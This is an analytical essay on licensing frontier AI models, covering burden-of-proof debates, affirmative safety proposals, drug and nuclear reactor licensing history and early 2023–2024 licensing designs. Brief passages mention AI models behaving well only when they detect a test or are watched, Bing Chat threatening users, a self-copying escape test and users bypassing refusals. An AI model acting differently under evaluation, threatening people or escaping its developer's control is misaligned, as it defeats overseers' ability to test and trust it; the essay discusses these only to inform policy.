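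If nobody had run the trial, a developer with the duty to produce evidence would have to wait, while an authority with that duty would have to pay for the trial or allow the model's release. Who has this duty also affects how much anyone learns. If the success rates stayed the same, a trial with about 730 volunteers would give the developer its 95 percent confidence. The developer has a reason to pay for this larger trial if it can't release the model without that result, but a reason to keep the trial small if release is the default.

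The right standard of proof depends on how much harm each mistake would do. With the invented losses used earlier, 1000 for releasing a dangerous model and 5 for blocking a safe one, blocking a model is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 0.5 percent, so the developer would have to show with 99.5 percent confidence that it is safe. Anyone who fears a larger loss should demand even more confidence, and eventually no trial could be large enough to provide it.

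In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models could meaningfully help novices make such weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, an option that a simple choice between approval and refusal leaves out.

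### The case for putting the burden on developers

The Future of Life Institute (2023), in *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps*, asked for licensing that would "place the burden of proving suitability for deployment on the developers". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, modeled the proposal on drug approval. A developer would have to show that its system posed no "undue risk" and that the expected benefits outweighed the harms. Without that evidence, the developer would not get a license, but the licensing authority would decide how much risk is "undue".

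*AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), a joint letter from the youth movement Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, went further. It would require the developer of an advanced system to demonstrate that the system is "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable". Requiring proof of more properties makes it easier for an authority to find one missing.

The usual reason for placing the burden on developers is that they create the risk and know most about it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that they have the newest models and the technical expertise, and that they are also the most likely to release something extremely dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues add that much of what developers learn about safety problems during development stays inside the company. Developers earn money from a release, while many of the possible harms fall on other people. A company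 that delays a model for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival. Companies left to themselves will therefore probably test less than the public would want.

Developers also have a reason not to write down the dangers they find. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies against documenting dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it. If developers can stay silent, a lack of evidence that a model is dangerous shows very little about whether it is safe.

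All this makes a strong case for requiring developers to produce and pay for evidence, but a weaker one for refusing them a license whenever the evidence is inconclusive, because patients and other users also lose when a safe model stays off the market. Developers can also be required to produce evidence without being given the power to judge it. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that the companies racing to ship products now also decide whether they are safe, whereas drug companies run their trials under a framework set by the regulator.

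The most developed version of the idea is affirmative safety, which Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) define in *Affirmative safety* as a proactive case that a developer's activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. An absence of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. The regulator would choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major biological weapons risk or a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They don't specify whether these limits apply per year, per model or per company, which would greatly affect what a developer had to prove.

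Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about how a model behaves, what happens inside it, how it was trained and how the company operates. Behavior alone is not enough because two models can give identical answers even though one follows instructions consistently and the other may follow them only when its inputs suggest it is being watched. Developers could be asked to prove that their tools for inspecting a model's internal workings can tell the two apart. But in 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which the most common kind of research into those workings had meaningfully strengthened a safety argument, and they knew of few formal guarantees for frontier models.

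Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, would prohibit AI development above a threshold of computing power unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety. They criticize companies' own scaling policies for reversing the burden of proof by letting a company continue until an evaluation reveals a danger. But they also write that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), noted that researchers had called for evidence of safety without specifying what it should look like.

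### The problem of an impossible proof

Critics take these admissions as a reason to reject the whole approach. The idea reached the White House in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a possible process for releasing models "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replies that this demand is less reassuring than it sounds because it doesn't specify what would count as safe, who would decide or how long a developer would need to prove it.

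No one can test every use of a general-purpose model, and Bengio and colleagues find that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviors. Even if the limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each use of a model, which is the easiest version to test, a developer would need about 300,000 representative trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident of meeting it. A model with millions of users could still fail often while meeting that limit.

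A law that requires proof nobody can give amounts to a ban that no legislature has openly voted for. Officials who don't want a ban will have to accept less than the law requires, and can choose which companies to accept it from. Castro (2026) makes the political part of this argument in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He expects technical decisions to become political once companies need permission, and points to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. He argues that the dispute would have looked very different if the government could have held up every commercial release of the company's frontier models. He would rather give CAISI more money to evaluate models and develop safeguards against specific risks.

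However, the government can exercise discretion over AI models without a formal licensing process. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that an executive order of June 2 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The government still restricted two Anthropic models later that month. Writing afterwards for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) opposed both formal and informal processes in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, but argued that an informal process without a public standard can be worse, because a formal one at least allows for published reasons and appeals.

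The objection is decisive against a law that requires proof of safety in general. It has less force against the Future of Life Institute's original test, because a developer can argue that a risk is not "undue" without proving that it is zero. But the vagueness that helps the institute answer the charge of an undeclared ban also gives officials more discretion, which makes Castro's worry more serious.

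### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Other critics would require the government to justify a restriction first. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The analyst Martijn Rasser would also put the burden on the government. American courts have set different standards, upholding limits on leaded gasoline without proof of actual harm in the Ethyl case but demanding a finding of significant risk in the Benzene case. In the trial with 40 volunteers, a high standard for the government would mean releasing the model, since the chance that it is over the limit is only 35 percent.

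Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent anyone from gathering that evidence. They compare calls for evidence-based AI policy to the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s, and complain that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. The comparison shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but doctors in the 1960s had a great deal of data on smokers, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

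Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. None of the 15 process goals they list is a licensing gate, which would be substantive by their definition. Their argument therefore supports a duty to produce evidence but does not settle who should lose if that evidence is inconclusive.

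The two camps are closer on that duty than their language suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also call for registration, evaluation and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that this proposal gives regulators no particular role. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, asks policymakers to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

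Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report takes no side, but its first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described two ways to reduce the dilemma. Some frameworks trigger safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and others require evidence of safety before release. An inconclusive result would not trigger safeguards under the first approach but would block release under the second. Reporting duties ease the dilemma by producing evidence sooner, but they can't remove it while the tests remain unreliable.

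*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) favors resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm wherever it comes from. It argues that precaution suits AI poorly because AI's risks are so hard to determine before deployment. Someone who shares this view might respond to the trial above by releasing the model and tightening the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would also stop an attacker who had never used AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) calls for a stronger justification the more a measure acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A licensing requirement enacted by Congress would follow normal lawmaking but would still do the first two.

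Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that freely available models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so restrictions can't gain much more time than that. But a few months could matter to a hospital that needs to repair its software, and they acknowledge that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also concede that governments have so far done little to build resilience. Until that changes, relying on resilience means releasing the doubtful model without the defenses that were supposed to make its release acceptable.

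### Positions in between

If the burden of proof grew with capability, most models would not have to meet the strictest standard. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute endorsed a tiered licensing scheme, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. If a middle tier required 60 percent confidence and the top tier 95 percent, the model in the example would pass in the middle tier but fail in the top one.

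The authority would then need a reliable way to sort models into tiers. Training compute is a poor guide, partly because developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers. A sorting error does little harm if it only makes a company register a model unnecessarily, but it does much more if it keeps a safe model off the market. The burden of proof would also be heaviest for the most capable models, for which the tests are weakest because these models are often the best at recognizing a test.

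The burden of proof could instead grow with the scale of release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that affirmative safety could encourage phased releases. For example, a developer might meet a modest standard to serve a few thousand vetted users, then use the results to argue for wider access. This would produce evidence that laboratory trials can't, but it can't work for a model whose weights anyone may download on the first day.

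Another approach is to have developers prove that they have taken specified precautions. A careful company could meet this burden because it can show an inspector how it protects the weights from theft, who can shut the model down and how it monitors use, even though it can't prove that nobody will ever misuse the model. Wasil and colleagues already count information security and emergency plans as evidence. Officials would also have less room to excuse companies they favor. However, a company could take every required precaution and still release a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence of how well current risk management works in practice, so a legislature would be guessing which precautions to require.

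Presuming approval after a deadline is one way to address delays in licensing. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* contrasts the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug takes to develop and register with the 10 to 15 months for which many AI models stay current. A six-month review could therefore use up about half of a model's commercial life. The developer carries the burden of proof until the deadline, and if the authority has not decided by then, the model is presumed approved.

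Both sides could exploit the deadline. A developer could submit thousands of pages and wait for the time to run out, and an overworked authority could refuse on the last day to protect itself. Starting the review period only when the file is complete, and requiring written reasons for a refusal, would help with both problems. But a deadline only determines what happens when the authority fails to answer. An official who reads the trial report on the first day still needs a rule for a model that is 65 percent likely to be under the limit.

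## Drug and reactor licensing before their tests matured

The United States began to license new drugs in 1938 and commercial nuclear reactors in 1954. In both cases, officials had to approve or refuse products years before scientists developed the methods regulators now depend on. The modern randomized trial did not exist in 1938, and in 1954 nobody had an accepted way to calculate the probability of a reactor accident. Supporters of licensing AI can therefore say that governments have not usually waited for valid tests before controlling a dangerous technology. They can also argue that licensing helps create the tests it needs, though the history of drugs supports this better than the history of reactors does.

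### Drug approval before the modern trial

Under the federal drug law of 1906, officials could inspect medicines already on sale and remove dangerous ones, but companies needed no permission to start selling. In 1937 an American company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, and about 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to show the government that a new drug was safe before selling it.

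Historians usually date the modern controlled trial to 1948, when British researchers published a study that had randomly assigned tuberculosis patients to an antibiotic or to bed rest. The 1938 drug law, written before testing methods were settled, required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", so officials could demand more as science improved, without a new law. Congress could write the same phrase into an AI law, but officials would still have to decide what to do when the best available tests were poor.

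The law let a company start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless officials objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept sending the application back as incomplete. By 1961 her main worry was nerve damage. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, which nobody had tested for. Kelsey had no valid test for that harm, but her delay kept thalidomide off the American market long enough for doctors abroad to discover it. The case is a strong example of option value, the benefit of waiting for more information. But the law restricted only sales, and the company had meanwhile given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors as an experimental drug. A licensing rule that covered the release of AI models but not internal deployment or early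 access would leave the same gap.

In 1962, after the thalidomide crisis, Congress began requiring proof that a drug works. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, finds in a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that much of the modern system for judging effectiveness was in place before the crisis. Officials had built up methods and evidence while reviewing safety. This makes sense because it is hard to judge whether a toxic drug is safe enough without asking how it helps the patient.

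Carpenter gives licensing only part of the credit for better drug testing. Pharmacology and statistics were advancing anyway, and the FDA took much of its approach to testing drugs in phases from cancer researchers. So drug licensing and drug testing developed together over several decades, each helping to improve the other.

### Why a gate makes companies test more

The trial with 40 volunteers showed why a company tests more when it can't release a product without the results. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) find the same incentive in drug regulation, and add that companies run their tests closer to the way the regulator wants.

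In a hypothetical example, a company thinks its new drug has an 80 percent chance of being safe. It will earn 100 if the drug is safe and lose 50 in lawsuits if it isn't. A trial that would show whether the drug is safe costs 20. If the company may sell without a trial, it expects to earn 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70. If it runs the trial first and sells the drug only if it is safe, it expects to earn 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60, so it skips the trial. Under a rule that requires 95 percent confidence in the drug's safety, the company can't sell without a trial, so it runs one because it expects to earn 60 rather than nothing.

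A gate can create demand for evidence, but the argument for it fails if scientists cannot supply that evidence at a price companies will pay. In the same example, the company would pay up to 80 for a trial. If the trial costs 90, the company drops a medicine that was probably safe. If nobody knows how to design an informative trial, the gate becomes the undeclared ban that critics fear.

A drug company also expects to bring the regulator more products. Carpenter and Ezell point out that new drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a very profitable company wants a good reputation with the people who will judge its next application. Frontier AI developers release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs, which should strengthen this incentive.

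Companies' record after approval suggests that the regulator's veto matters a great deal. Regulators often approve a drug on condition that the company carries out further studies. For drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later, and had submitted another 8 for review. Carpenter cites a later study of drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, in which more than seven in ten commitments and reports were late by the end of 2020. Companies produce evidence much more reliably when they need it to sell a product than when they are already selling it. These figures are a reason to worry about proposals to release AI models first and require the safety research later.

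### Medicines that arrived late

The main evidence against drug licensing concerns medicines that patients received late or never. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and he found little sign that the drugs still being introduced worked better. Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many drugs had reached British patients well before American ones, a delay that became known as the "drug lag".

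It is hard to know how much of this the law caused. The number of new drugs had already started to fall before 1962, and it fell in Britain too. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless or harmful. Still, a requirement for long and expensive trials must stop some good medicines, as the invented company above would have stopped its own. Officials may also give too little weight to this harm, because the victims of a bad drug are usually easier to identify than the people a missing drug would have saved.

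The FDA has responded partly by accepting earlier evidence. Since 1992 it has had a faster approval route for drugs that improve a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. For example, doctors can see a tumor shrink long before they know whether patients live longer. According to Carpenter, researchers still dispute whether drugs approved this way bring the promised benefits. Capability evaluations for AI are also surrogates, but weaker ones, because no one has been able to compare a model's test scores with the catastrophes they are supposed to predict.

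Carpenter and Ezell decline to judge whether approval regulation has been worthwhile, even for drugs. Their caution seems right, because the drug record shows that requiring approval can produce evidence, but not whether that evidence justified the delay.

### Reactors without accident probabilities

Reactor regulators couldn't use trials to measure how often reactors melted down, because that would have meant destroying large numbers of them. Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for licensing reactors. In the official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) describe how the AEC judged applications case by case because designs varied too much for universal standards. The chairman of the AEC's expert advisory committee told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

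The AEC relied on precautions that could work even if its judgment was wrong. It preferred sites far from cities. It assumed that a serious accident would happen, typically a break in a large cooling pipe, and made pessimistic assumptions about how the safety systems would perform. Plants needed backup equipment in case those systems failed, and a containment building to hold in the radioactive material if everything else failed. The AEC also required a company to get a construction permit to build the reactor and, once it had finished, an operating license to run it.

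These precautions weakened as reactors grew. Companies wanted to build closer to customers, which removed some of the protection that distance had provided. Between 1963 and 1969, the AEC issued 38 construction permits for reactors larger than the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant, which had not yet started up. Operating experience came from reactors of 200 megawatts or less. In 1967 a task force concluded that in some accidents the containment building might not hold, so public safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling system.

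Then researchers tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the result surprised the investigators. The AEC tried to keep it from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. It hurried out interim rules, and then had to hold 135 days of hearings on them. The agency was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and Walker and Wellock conclude that its handling of the tests supported critics who thought it put promotion first. So requiring a license doesn't guarantee that the regulator will welcome evidence, particularly evidence that casts doubt on plants it has already licensed.

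The first major attempt to calculate the probability of a severe reactor accident came in 1975, more than twenty years after licensing began. For the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen used fault trees, in which an analyst starts with an accident, works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it, and combines their probabilities. The team found the risk very small compared with the risks from fires, dam failures or plane crashes. Critics said the study had missed many possible paths to an accident, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing from the AEC, withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary.

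Two months later, about half the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. Regulators had prepared mostly for a large pipe to break. Even so, the containment building held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor escaped. The strongest argument for the early reactor rules is that layers of protection worked against an accident regulators had not seriously considered. That argument does not depend on anyone's ability to calculate the risk.

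### Fermi 1

Fermi 1 is the most instructive reactor for the AI debate because the AEC approved its construction against its own experts' advice. In January 1956, a group of utilities called the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build it about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, and engineers knew much less about this type than about ordinary reactors.

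The AEC's advisory committee found "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run at this site without danger to the public. It recommended more experiments and doubted that the company could answer the open questions on schedule. The AEC's staff was more optimistic, because the company had promised to run tests. During the review, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony.

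In August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue one before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". American officials feared losing what another commissioner had called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. An AI licensing authority would face similar pressure from anyone who believed the United States was in a race with China.

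The AEC refused to give the committee's report to the governor of Michigan. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the agency to publish such reports and to hold public hearings on every reactor application. An AI law could also require publication of expert reports, which costs little and makes it harder for officials to overrule the experts quietly, though the experts may still be wrong.

Three labor unions challenged the permit, and in 1960 an appeals court sided with them, ruling that the AEC had to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). For a construction permit, the AEC needed only enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk. It could leave the definitive safety finding until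 the company applied to operate the finished reactor. Justice Brennan reasoned that the technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve the remaining problems during construction. The justices also gave weight to the agency's reading of the law, which today's courts would be less ready to do.

The unions feared that once the company had spent a fortune, the AEC would find it very hard to refuse the operating license. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the agency had no authority to consider the investment, and that the company was building at its own risk. Even after licensing, the reactor would have to reach full power in steps, with a public hearing at each one. Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, disagreed, writing that after a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant.

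Fermi 1 started up at low power in 1963 and received its high-power license in December 1965. The next summer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, workers noticed that the sodium coolant was much too hot as it left some fuel assemblies. The nuclear engineer Touran (2022) writes that the operators suspected a blockage and rearranged some assemblies to investigate. On October 5, 1966, they were raising the power again and had reached about 30 percent when the radiation alarms went off. Tashimo (1970) adds in *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work* that the control rods were in an unusual position and several temperatures were abnormally high.

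Two fuel assemblies had partly melted after a piece of zirconium came loose and blocked 97 percent of their coolant. Engineers had added the zirconium in 1959 as a precaution against a meltdown. They later decided that the accident it was meant to guard against was impossible, and they never replaced it. This illustrates Sunstein's warning that every precaution carries its own risk.

The operators shut the reactor down manually, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi*, a short history of the plant, records no abnormal releases. Repairs and investigation took three years and nine months. The reactor then ran again until 1972, when its owners decided to close it.

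Both sides can cite this accident. The advisers were right that engineers didn't know enough about the reactor in 1956, and ten years and two approvals later, its operators still missed the significance of hot coolant for months. But the accident happened at under a third of full power, alarms detected it, and nobody outside was hurt. The gradual increase in power probably helped, because a reactor produces less heat at low power. One accident can't show how close Detroit came to something worse, since it never seriously tested the containment building. It also can't show whether Douglas was right about momentum, because the AEC licensed the finished reactor but might have done so without it.

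Douglas's worry applies to AI. If developers need a license only for release, they will apply after spending huge sums on training, and officials will know it. A permit could be required before training instead, but officials would then have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Carpenter and Ezell on frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell find that most of the features that make approval regulation workable for drugs are missing or uncertain in frontier AI.

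| What the system needs | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product with clear limits | A specific molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Known companies | A sponsor behind each application | A few large developers, but many businesses that adapt their models |
| Measurable harms | Known injuries with established statistics | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
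| Visible testing | Registered trials in hospitals | Private tests with inconsistent records |
| Visible development | Insurers, doctors and police make secret sales difficult | Large training runs may be detectable, small modifications much less so |

Nobody can say exactly when a modified AI model becomes a new product. If a developer gets approval for a model and a customer then fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples), its dangerous abilities may change. Requiring approval for every change would overwhelm the regulator with applications, while approving only the original would miss some dangerous versions. Evidence is also harder to combine. Doctors can pool thousands of reports about one drug because all the patients took the same molecule, but an accident with a modified model may be weak evidence about the original. A failed drug can also be stored safely, whereas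 someone could steal an unreleased model and use it.

The problem with measuring harm goes deeper. Carpenter sets it out with a simple model from insurance, in which the total harm is

*X = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N*

Here *N* is the number of harmful events in a period, and each *Y* is the harm done by one of them. For example, if a million people take a drug and one in 10,000 suffers liver damage that costs $200,000 to treat, the expected number of cases is 100 and the expected total cost is $20 million. To make this estimate, doctors need to know what liver damage looks like, how often it happens and how bad it gets. For an AI catastrophe, analysts have no record of *N* and no good idea of *Y*.

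They also lack a complete list of what could go wrong. If analysts identify four kinds of catastrophe and give each a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening is at least 1 percent, and it is 4 percent if no two can happen together. Any kind they missed can only add to that. Carpenter and Ezell note that the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. To extend the list, Carpenter suggests that experts write detailed stories of hypothetical AI disasters, much as armies hold war games. But he warns that officials shouldn't impose the strictest possible rule just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

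Harm from AI can also spread well beyond the people who chose to use it. Most drugs injure only those who take them, so a country with strict rules can largely protect its own patients. A dangerous model from a country with lax rules could harm people everywhere, so Carpenter and Ezell think common international standards matter far more for AI than for drugs. They see an encouraging precedent in Europe, which once had weaker drug rules than the United States but raised its standards, without the United States lowering its own to compete.

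Checking on AI developers would take many people. The US government had over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and Carpenter and Ezell find no similar workforce for AI. They see enforcement as one of the two greatest obstacles to licensing AI. The other is that AI evaluation does not match drug regulation, which relies on large samples and well-defined risks.

They leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI, which would be more workable if the cost of training kept the number of frontier developers small, if the companies that supply computing power could reveal unreported training runs, and if evaluators agreed on standard tests. In the meantime, they recommend learning from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and considering combining different kinds of regulation. Carpenter adds that a government could use a registration scheme to learn how much useful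 evidence each extra requirement produces and how often companies evade it.

This advice is sensible but fits poorly with Carpenter and Ezell's account of incentives. If companies test thoroughly because they can't sell without approval, lighter rules will produce less of the evidence that a later approval requirement would need. Carpenter and Ezell also concede that the worst harms may occur while governments are still experimenting, and may be hard to recover from.

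### How far the precedents carry over

Drug licensing is a good precedent for an AI model's ordinary mistakes, such as bad medical advice, but a poor one for catastrophes. Because copies of a model are more alike than any two patients, a developer can run the model a million times and count its ordinary mistakes more cheaply than a drug company can count side effects. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, doctors can learn from the early cases in time to protect others, but if a model helps one user in ten million make a weapon, the first case may be the disaster.

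Reactors are the better comparison for rare disasters, but reactor engineers could use physics to estimate how much energy an accident might release. At Fermi 1, they built a steel shell to contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, which was larger than any expert in the case thought at all likely. No one can similarly calculate the most damage an AI model could do. Even for reactors, the containment calculations for small ones did not carry over to large ones. AI developers also build each generation beyond the range of their experience, and they have much less theory to guide them.

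A malfunctioning reactor usually gives physical signs, though at Fermi 1 people misread them for months. The signs from an AI model are less dependable, because a model can behave differently when it detects signs of a test, and a stolen copy may run unmonitored. The AEC's idea of raising power in steps applies to AI as phased release, though not to models whose weights are public.

Carpenter thinks AI regulation may be easier to undo than drug regulation because doctors, insurers and companies have not yet built their work around it, though he says this needs more research. If he is right, a government could try a temporary licensing rule with less risk of being stuck with a bad one, although some harm from delay would still be permanent.

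Lawmakers and regulators learned a great deal from disasters in both older systems. Congress created premarket drug review after the deaths of 1937 and strengthened it after thalidomide, and nuclear regulators rewrote their rules on operator training after Three Mile Island. An AI authority could also start with poor tests and improve them after accidents of that size, but not after a catastrophe that left nobody to revise the rules. To guard against such a catastrophe, it would have to learn from near misses and research, and use precautions that work even when the tests are wrong.

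## The first designs for licensing frontier AI, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, researchers and campaigners drew up concrete designs for licensing frontier AI. They borrowed from the FDA and from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft, and they knew that the tests for AI weren't ready. Each design includes a step at which an official would need a valid test, and a fallback if none exists. While the tests remain poor, officials would have to use the fallback to decide most of the hard cases.

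### *Frontier AI Regulation*

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 23 co-authors, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They thought three problems set frontier models apart from other software.

The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that developers may not know what a model can do. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can appear suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Users also find new abilities after release. For example, they discovered that models solve more problems when asked to reason step by step. An official could test a model thoroughly, approve it, and learn a year later that it can do much more than it could when tested.

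The "deployment safety problem" is that safeguards are unreliable. Users find prompts that get around a model's refusals, and whether a capability causes harm often depends on who uses it and why, which a developer can't know during training.

The "proliferation problem" is that models spread beyond their developers' control. In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later research suggested such imitations fall short of the original.

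Because thieves can take a model before its release, the authors considered requiring a license to develop frontier models as well as one to deploy them. The two would require very different evidence. For a development license, a company might have to show that it can protect the weights from theft, keeps a register of risks and safety incidents, and assesses the risks before each training run. An inspector could check all of this without knowing what the model will be able to do. The campaign group ControlAI later proposed licenses with conditions of this kind. There are precedents in the United States, where the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

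A deployment license would depend on what the model can do, so the official would need a valid test to sort the finished model into one of four classes. If the model almost certainly poses no severe risk, the company may release it without extra restrictions. If it poses severe risks but also has safe uses, the company must add safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities. If no safeguard reduces the risk with enough confidence, the company must keep the model back and should consider deleting it. If the results are inconclusive, the paper suggests restricting who may receive the model's weights and monitoring the model closely. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the official could move it to the safe class.

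So an inconclusive test would lead to a monitored release. Monitoring is a reasonable way to learn about common kinds of misuse, but a year without incident provides little evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a model is harmless and that it has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. After a year without a catastrophe, the probability that the model is dangerous would fall only from 50 to 49.7 percent. Monitoring provides more evidence if it also detects near misses and failed attempts. But many models stay current for only 10 to 15 months, so the company might be retiring the model by the time the official reaches a verdict.

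The law would also have to specify which models need a license. The paper identified "no rigorous method" for telling in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous. It discussed covering every general-purpose model trained with more than, say, 10^26 operations. Anyone can calculate this number before training starts, and a company that can pay for so much computing can probably also afford to comply. However, as algorithms improve, models below the threshold become more dangerous, and someone could take an open model from just below it and train it further. The paper also discussed covering only models likely to outperform the best model already shown to be safe, but regulators would then need a valid test for the older model.

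The authors thought that licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities, where other rules looked inadequate, and that it might burden the models of 2023 too heavily. They worried that premature rules would be hard to change and that a regulator without enough expertise would fall under the industry's influence. They also worried that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licenses, and that "narrow political interests" could abuse the government's power to withhold them. The authors disagreed about how to define a frontier model. Some wanted the law to cover any attempt to advance general capabilities, so that nobody would have to judge a model's dangers before deciding whether the law applied to it.

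Later measures and proposals in the United States were much lighter than a license. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the figure of 10^26 operations only to determine which developers had to report to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By 2026, Gillian Hadfield, one of the co-authors, was arguing for a registry, and OpenAI, which had employed several other co-authors, was proposing government evaluations that could not block a release.

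### Licensing in the Senate in 2023

For a few months in 2023, a licensing law looked possible. At a Senate hearing in May, Altman proposed that an agency license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and that models have to pass specific tests before release. One example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. His plan would work only if someone could design valid tests for such abilities.

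Matheny was more concerned about proliferation. *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes his request for a rule that would stop developers from freely sharing sufficiently large and capable models with other countries and require security guarantees before deployment. With the methods available in 2023, officials could check a model's size and its developer's security, but they could not reliably tell whether the model had a particular dangerous capability.

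The framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September relied least on test results. To get a license, a company would have needed to maintain programs for risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting. An official can confirm that a company has a testing program even if the tests are poor.

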